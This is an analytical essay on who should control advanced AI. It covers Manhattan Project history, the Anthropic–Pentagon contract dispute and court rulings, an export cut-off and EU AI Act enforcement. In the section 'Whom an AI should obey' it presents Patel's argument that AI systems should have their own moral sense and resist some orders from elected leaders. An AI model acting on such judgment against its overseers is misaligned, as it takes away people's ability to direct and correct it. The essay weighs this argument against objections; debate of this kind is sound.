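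The state had jurisdiction, ownership and command over the Manhattan Project, and could have halted it at any time. Democratic control was very thin, because Congress controlled the funding but did not know what it was paying for. The possibility that Germany might also have been building a bomb is a serious defence of the secrecy, but it justifies only a temporary surrender of control and does not explain how the public would get control back.

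Congress took up that question after the war, and for a time the public debate was lively. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against a bill that they thought would leave the armed forces with too much power, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It barred patents on atomic weapons. It made information about weapons and the production of fissionable material secret, whoever had discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for the worst disclosures.

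In 1947 a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, took over the laboratories and factories from the army. Private companies and universities still ran many of them under contract. The president decided how many bombs to make. Congress set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to supervise the programme, and the Act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". On paper, this was unusually strong oversight. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the committee to be probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

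The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb shows that the arrangement returned some control from the executive to Congress but gave very little to voters. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme and most of the commissioners agreed with them, while the joint committee's chairman pressed hard for the bomb. Elected politicians took part in the debate, but nearly all of it happened in secret among people with clearances. The public learned of the question partly because a senator on the committee let it slip on television. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

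Scholars have mostly been gloomy about democratic control of nuclear weapons. Dahl wrote in 1953 that on atomic energy "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He blamed secrecy for leaving decisions to a few people, but thought this might be a temporary adjustment to a new situation. By 1985 he was writing that Americans had never had control over nuclear weapons. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* that the bomb had greatly enlarged the power of the presidency. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, agreed that the bomb poses profound problems for constitutional government, but thought the end of the Cold War should allow more deliberation.

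Nuclear weapons are hard to control democratically, partly because of the weapons themselves and partly because of choices about how to manage them. A president who has minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot consult Congress, but secrecy about general strategy is often a policy choice. Van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that some ideas about nuclear strategy fit democracy better than others, but that none fits it well enough. The distinction between limits set by the technology and choices about managing it is also useful for AI. Officials may have good reason to hide the details of a dangerous capability, but this does not explain why they would need to hide their rules for approving models.

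### Where the comparison with AI fails

The atomic bomb was a government project from an early stage, so in 1946 Congress was mainly deciding which part of the state should run it. Private companies built general-purpose AI with private money, and they have shareholders, lawyers and lobbyists to defend their position. A government that wants control must take some of it from these companies. Pettit's worry about lobbying is therefore central to AI, though it had limited relevance to the wartime project.

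Atomic energy had no ordinary customers in 1946. When civilian power stations became realistic, Congress loosened the government's monopoly, and from 1954 private companies could own reactors under licence. AI already has a vast number of civilian users. A monopoly like that of 1946 would disrupt their work, and officials could hardly hide it from them. Wide use helps democratic control because people who use a technology every day can complain about it and may vote on it, but it can also make them unwilling to accept restrictions that protect others.

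The remaining difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that model weights can be copied. Someone who stole a bomb design in 1946 still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took enormous factories to make, so the state monopoly on fissionable material could survive a leak of the design. A monopoly on weights might end with a single theft. This gives governments a reason to act early and guard laboratories closely, at the stage when outsiders can see least. Copying therefore makes public control of AI harder than public control of the bomb, although civilian use makes it easier.

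### Citizens in court

Elections let citizens choose who governs. Pettit also wants citizens to be able to contest particular decisions in the media, the courts or the streets, or through organisations that act for them. In November 2026 the American nonprofits Public Citizen (a consumer group), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

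The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, and that the pursuit of self-improving AI is itself unlawful. Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

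Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, which could help them meet this requirement. A worried citizen who had spent nothing probably could not sue.

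A lawsuit has some advantages over a vote. The judge has to respond to the plaintiffs' arguments, and if the case survives long enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents that no voter could obtain. A suit also lets citizens act against companies directly, without waiting for Congress or an agency. But nobody elected the four nonprofits, and other members of the public want the opposite. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued several of the same companies for agreeing to slow down, which they call an illegal restraint on competition.

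Elected officials are using the courts too. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in November, so the pause does not show that a court can impose one.

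Under Dahl's test, the public would not surrender the decision if a judge granted the nonprofits' request. The judge would have to explain the order openly, higher courts could reverse it, and elected legislators could change the law behind it. The request still fits awkwardly with the idea that the public should decide. The judge must rule on whether the companies are breaking California law, not on how much risk Americans want to accept, and an order from one county's court could reshape a national industry.

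## The argument that elected governments should decide

People who want the state to have the final say over AI often begin with power rather than with expertise. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it power comparable to that of a state.
2. Only people whom citizens can remove should hold power of that kind.
3. Citizens cannot remove the executives of AI companies.
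4. Elected governments should therefore make the final decisions about advanced AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about executives. A board can dismiss a chief executive and customers can go elsewhere, but a citizen who owns no shares and buys nothing can do neither. The other two premises are more disputed, and even if all three are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Someone could accept them and still think that nobody should have this power, or that enough companies should build AI that none becomes as strong as a state. The argument must also assume that somebody will hold the power and that an elected government is the best available choice.

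### A principle and a prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. Dwarkesh Patel quotes the memo on his podcast, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, but disagrees with the argument. Aschenbrenner thought it insane to expect the American government to let a San Francisco start-up develop AI far beyond human ability, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted one, partly because he doubted that start-ups could protect their models' weights from Chinese spies, and partly because he preferred an established chain of command to the judgement of one chief executive.

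Aschenbrenner therefore both predicted that the state would step in and recommended that it should. Two writers separated these claims in 2026. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defended the recommendation in a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces at length. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Much of his case concerns interpretation. Suppose a company allows the army to use autonomous weapons only for defence. Somebody then has to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence, and whoever decides is making military policy. Luckey thinks this must be someone the people can "elect and unelect". He sells weapons to the Pentagon and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but his point about interpretation is good.

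Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but makes a harsher argument that does not depend on democracy. He says international law matters only where someone can enforce it, so relations between states depend on power. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI is that important, a company that builds it and insists on deciding how it is used is creating a rival to the American military, which no state will tolerate. In his view, the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. Thompson admits that current models are not yet that powerful.

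Thompson's argument would work just as well in a dictatorship, since a dictator has at least as much reason to crush a rival. He predicts what will happen to a company that resists, but this doesn't show that the government would be right. Luckey's argument does justify the government's authority, but only while citizens can actually remove the people in charge. If a president used AI to rig an election, Luckey's justification would no longer hold, while Thompson's prediction would be unaffected.

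### The contract and the two refused uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested both versions. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described its origins in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). In the summer of 2024, under President Biden, the Department of Defense agreed to use Claude for classified work. Among other uses, the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the arrangement to as much as $200 million in the summer of 2025 and kept these two limits.

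The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had no complaint about the limits then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which ordinary customers could not carry out.

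In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and kill targets by itself, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

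That same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude. The executive took the remarks as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report that Stratechery quotes. Anthropic denied having objected, and Amodei told the department so before it acted against the company. But officials later cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

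On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would either use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified use.

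The formal designations of 3 March were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. They shut Anthropic out of the department's systems and contractors' work for the department. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a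 war.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. In its risk assessment, a four-page memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off the model once it was running on the military's systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it.

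Government lawyers stopped defending that part of the memo and argued instead that the government had lost trust in Anthropic. At a hearing in July they had also argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lin replied in her ruling that any supplier's model would raise the same concern. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and criticised the government in public. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

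The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. Its case arose under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that any person, not only an adversary, might "manipulate" a product to affect how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic does this deliberately when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but thought the statute did not require a bad motive.

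The majority also rejected the speech claim, in a passage that appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work throughout. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a term that the department considered essential.

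Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history. She noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that nobody called Anthropic a risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The timing cannot settle which conclusion is right, because Amodei's final refusal of the contract term was also a public statement. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. Wanting dependable military software could explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, the measure before the appeals court, but not why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from commercial partners.

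Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the question about speech. She believed Congress had not meant to let the government blacklist a company for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's records describe the threats it had in mind.

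Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

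Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may decline to buy a model that comes with limits, but they disagreed about what else the government may do to the seller. The majority's definition of "manipulate" could also affect other companies. Ball understood that OpenAI had not written the same limits into its agreement and would instead rely on technical safeguards, such as a model that recognises and refuses requests for mass surveillance. A model trained to refuse seems to fit the majority's definition at least as well as a contract clause does.

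### Whether AI gives a company the power of a state

Patel thinks AI is comparable to industrialisation, not nuclear weapons, because a bomb does one thing and AI has thousands of uses across the economy. Factories made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses rather than giving the government command of every factory. Patel would do the same with AI, for example by banning cyberattacks whether a person or a model carries them out.

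Thompson could reply that a technology with thousands of uses gives its owner more power than a bomb would. A company whose model runs the country's offices, laboratories and power stations could pressure a government in many ways short of violence. He could also point out that the comparison came from Amodei. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued similarly in November, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier models in support of the Pentagon.

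Whether a company has the power of a state depends on whether others can offer the same technology, so its warnings about that technology do not show that it has such power. Patel accepts that no government would tolerate a veto by the only company able to build nuclear weapons, but he counts about half a dozen competitors the Pentagon could have turned to. The premise about state-like power is therefore much weaker while several companies are close to the frontier, and would become much stronger if one pulled far ahead.

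### Refusing to sell and ruling

Anthropic's defenders argue that a company that declines a contract decides only what it will do itself, not what the government does. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth told him that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court in May, saying the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

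The Pentagon's better reply concerns its dependence on Anthropic. In February 2026 Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems, and Trump gave departments six months to replace it. Patel, who otherwise sides with Anthropic, says that as defence secretary he would probably have rejected its terms. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to his Starlink satellites while keeping the right to cancel if he judged that Congress had not authorised a war. No army could safely rely on the satellites under such a clause, even though it sounds reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that such terms create.

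How far this argument applies to Anthropic depends on the details. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would have given Anthropic a part in live operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits, and the company had no technical means of enforcing those. The military can deal with most of the risk of a sudden cut-off by holding its own copy of the model and negotiating a long notice period.

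Refusals would matter more if every leading company refused the same things. The government would have no alternative supplier, and the companies would in effect have passed a law that nobody had voted for. Tech Policy Press calls such terms "reverse regulation", in which private firms set rules for public institutions. It accepts that suppliers commonly and legally restrict how customers use their products, but argues that basic questions of privacy and national security belong in public law.

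### Property, contract and punishment

Ball grants, for the sake of argument, that the Pentagon may ask for "all lawful uses". But he finds the phrase odd, because a contract for a missile does not say that the buyer may use it for every lawful purpose, and because the phrase leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, he says, the administration would decide until a court stopped it.

Ball objects mainly to the punishment. In his view, the government set its terms unilaterally and then set out to destroy the company for declining them. He regards this as effectively a seizure of private property, and compares Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings to the sanctions that governments impose on foreign enemies. He argues that even the narrower designation could reshape an industry, and asks whether Microsoft would have become what it is if the Pentagon had barred its contractors from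 using Windows in the early 1990s.

When Ball worked in the White House, foreign officials worried that American policy changed with every election. He told them to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft, not the government. He thinks they will find this less convincing if a president can ruin a company for refusing a contract. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* adds that the government's conduct should worry people whether or not they share Anthropic's views on weapons and surveillance.

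A defender of elected authority can answer that property rights have always had limits. Legislatures ban dangerous products, license others and sometimes require companies to sell. This is true, but these precedents support acting through statutes that apply to everyone and give companies a hearing. Luckey's argument does not require the punishment, because elected leaders would have kept full authority over the military if they had cancelled the contract and bought from OpenAI. Thompson can explain why a state would go further, but his explanation is the state's power to use force. He himself wrote that Hegseth's announcement seemed to go beyond what the law allowed.

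The phrase "elected government" is also ambiguous in this case, because the administration and Congress are both elected. The statute in the California case lets the secretary exclude a supplier only after finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and it requires him to explain this to congressional committees. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical letters with no such explanation. An administration that claimed to be defending democratic authority had thus skipped a step that Congress had written into law to check it. In the Washington case, which involved a different statute, the majority held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers.

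### Whom an AI should obey

The premise that only removable people should hold great power depends on citizens being able to remove them. Patel doubts that citizens will still be able to do so if AI does most of the government's work. He expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants. If developers succeed in making these systems follow instructions, the people in office will have employees who never refuse an order.

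Human refusals have mattered a great deal. Border guards in Berlin did not shoot at the crowds in 1989, and the East German regime fell. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it up the chain of command, although his instructions required him to. Patel concludes that AI systems should have a robust moral sense of their own, so that some orders remain hard to carry out, even when an elected leader gives them.

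Patel admits that somebody has to choose those morals, and that people disagree about what counts as virtue and what counts as misalignment. He thinks it very dangerous for a government to dictate the morals, and prefers an idea of Amodei's, in which companies train models on different sets of principles and users pick the one they like. This works well for a person choosing a writing assistant, but it does little for someone under surveillance, because the user is then the agency watching her, and the agency can choose the most obedient model on the market.

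Luckey could also reply that when a company trains a conscience into a model, it gives unelected people an influence over the army that is harder to see and remove than a contract clause. Patel's examples do not fully answer this. The border guards and Petrov were citizens making separate decisions, whereas a million copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. A legislature could partly address both concerns by deciding in public which orders a military AI must refuse, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. Voters, but not generals, could then change the list.

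### When the law is behind the technology

"Any lawful use" is a reassuring limit only if the law already forbids the worst uses. Amodei pointed out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Ball gives the example of a weather app that tracks its users' location and sells the data. Intelligence agencies have been able to buy such data for years, and national security law often does not count this as surveillance. Most people were protected because an analyst needed time to study any one of them. AI removes that protection without any change in the law, and Patel expects the cost of watching everyone to keep falling.

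Americans have some constitutional protection for data they share with companies such as phone carriers, although Patel says they have none. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. But agencies can often buy similar data from brokers, so a large gap in protection remains. Officials can also stretch the law in secret. After 2001 the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

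Thompson shares the concern about surveillance and wants Congress to pass new laws and strengthen oversight. He objects to letting an unelected executive fill the gap until Congress acts, but someone will. Anthropic's terms would have given that role to the company, while the Pentagon's clause would have given it to officials whose interpretation of the law may be secret. Voters can at least replace the president who appoints those officials, though secrecy weakens that check. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy Americans' location data, "any lawful use" would no longer cover the kind of surveillance Amodei described, and much of the dispute over that clause would disappear.

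## The argument that development should be domestic

An elected government can make the final decisions about AI only if the people who develop it have to obey. In principle, those people could work anywhere. People who insist on domestic development argue that a state can enforce its law most easily against people, buildings and machines on its own soil, which matters most when a government wants to stop something. They also argue that a country that rents AI from abroad may find that someone else has switched it off or changed the terms, which matters most when a government wants to keep something running.

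### Reach

A government can send officials into a data centre on its own territory. A judge can order an engineer to testify and jail her if she refuses, an inspector can copy the logs, and the police can seize the chips. If the data centre is in another country, the government needs foreign help for each of these steps, and the other government may prefer to protect its own company.

The Fable 5 order shows how much a state can do with one letter when the developer is within its jurisdiction. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and announced the same day that it would comply. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check each user's nationality.

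European officials spent the following months trying to find out what had happened at two American companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but she still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November her officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, which was four months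 after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

Distance explains only part of this delay. American officials also seem to have relied on a private company's report before they issued the Fable 5 order. A government can act quickly against a company in its own country once it knows of a problem, but it may be no better than a foreign government at discovering the problem.

The reach argument depends at least as much on where the company, its senior people and its weights are as on where the chips are. Suppose a company in Toronto trains a model in a Norwegian data centre. Norway can cut the power, but engineers who have a copy of the weights can carry on elsewhere. Canada can order the company and its staff to stop, no matter where the chips are.

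### Dependence and the June cut-off

The June order was a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been generally available for only about a week, so few customers could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, also reported that the restored Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. American customers lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else did, but unlike foreign customers, they had elected representatives in Washington whom they could complain to and vote against.

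A cut-off will do more damage once AI is part of everyday work. Tran writes that a public service leaving its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. A state that cannot do all this has lost what Tran calls "retained option value", meaning an alternative it could use in practice.

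Foreign governments avoided quarrelling with Washington and talked mostly about their own weakness. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to move quickly on measures to reduce dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). A Commission spokesperson added that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe proposed a law to favour European technology and also proposed giving European companies priority access to low-carbon electricity, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*.

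Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He compared the danger of dependence to the 2008 financial crisis and called for "redundancy and diversity" (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). In 2008, many banks that thought they had spread their risks found that their investments fell together. A Canadian hospital that has contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has three suppliers, but the U.S. government can order all three to cut it off. To guard against this, the hospital needs a supplier under another government or a model it can run itself.

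The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects the views of European researchers, who agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not build anything like Fable 5 in competition with the United States. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them.

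Röttger's plan is cheaper and could work sooner. However, an American company cannot promise to disobey an order from the US government, so a contract alone would not have helped in June. The plan would depend mostly on the trade threats, which would have to deter the US government when it believed its own security was at stake.

### What AI sovereignty means

People who called for sovereignty in June wanted different things. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines it as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI requires. Under strong AI sovereignty, all of these come from domestic sources, while under the weak form trusted allies may control some of them. By this definition no country has strong sovereignty, since even American developers depend on chips from Taiwan.

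The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four senses in which states use the word "sovereignty". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI.

| Sense | What it means | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Public authority that has effective control inside the country | A government that controls the data and infrastructure on its territory |
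| Westphalian | Freedom from outside authority | South Korea's push for its own models after GPT-4 described islands that it governs as disputed with Japan |
| International legal | Recognition by other states | An AI guide that Singapore and Rwanda wrote for a forum of 108 small states |
| Interdependence | The ability to regulate what crosses the border | Rules that keep residents' data in the country |

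The reach argument is about domestic sovereignty. The dependence argument sounds as if it is about Westphalian sovereignty, but the June order fits that sense badly, because it gave no American official authority over a European office. The US government used its interdependence sovereignty, meaning its control over what crosses its borders, to stop an export. European governments have the same control over their borders, but it didn't help them, because a state can keep out a foreign product but cannot make a foreign supplier send one.

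Yew and colleagues compare the market for "sovereign" AI with the oil industry of the 20th century. American and British companies signed concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights over land in the Middle East, and gained a degree of control that challenged the authority of the host governments. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, language models and data centres. Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will define sovereignty to suit themselves, and that their customers will become vulnerable in much the same way.

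They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies took a resource away, while AI companies offer to supply one. This leaves a government that buys AI in a weaker position, since a government that expelled an oil company still had the oil, but one that falls out with its AI supplier may be left with ageing chips and no software updates.

### The European Union as the hard case

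The EU claims authority under its AI Act over models that companies build elsewhere and offer in Europe. If this authority is effective, a government can control development without hosting it, and the argument that development must be domestic to be within the law's reach is much weaker.

The Act requires every provider to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

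To enforce these duties, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

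A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act in 2026 but left these powers in place. The dates in the table come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), Christoph and, for older models, EUbusiness.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for newer general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
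| Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Disclosure by chatbots and labels on deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

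The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and asked more than 30 other companies for summaries of their training data. The office has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

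None of these powers lets the EU approve or refuse a training run in advance. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules while a company was still testing a model, unless the model got out and affected the EU market. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that arise during development, but exempts some research done before a product goes on sale. The summer's incidents may show where that exemption ends. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, and might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

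A large fine gives companies a reason to develop models more carefully. Because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world, customers elsewhere would benefit too. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding, which gives it some influence over design. But it would impose the fine after the harm, and a company in a close race might decide that a few months' lead was worth a fine of 3% of turnover.

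A market ban is harsher, but much of the harm would fall on Europeans. The developer would lose a large market but could still train its next model in California. European customers would lose the product, as they did in June, but this time because of their own authorities. The June order did not restrict training either, but American officials could have followed it with orders to the company's staff, data centres and chip suppliers, and the EU has no comparable option.

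Dependence on foreign AI can also make it harder for a government to enforce its laws against foreign suppliers. Newsit notes that formal investigations could worsen relations with Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A regulator may hesitate to punish a supplier whose government has just shown that it can cut off the supply. The EU therefore has some influence over how foreign companies develop AI, but only while those companies want European customers and Europeans could manage without the product.

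### What smaller programmes have bought

Canada, Switzerland and India have each tried to reduce their dependence with public money, in different ways.

In 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion for compute, including a public supercomputer, support for private data centres and help for small companies that rent chips. It promised up to C$240 million of this to Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, for computing in a new Canadian data centre. Cohere chose an American company, CoreWeave, to run the centre. The chips are in Canada and a Canadian developer is a customer for them, but their operator is still subject to American law.

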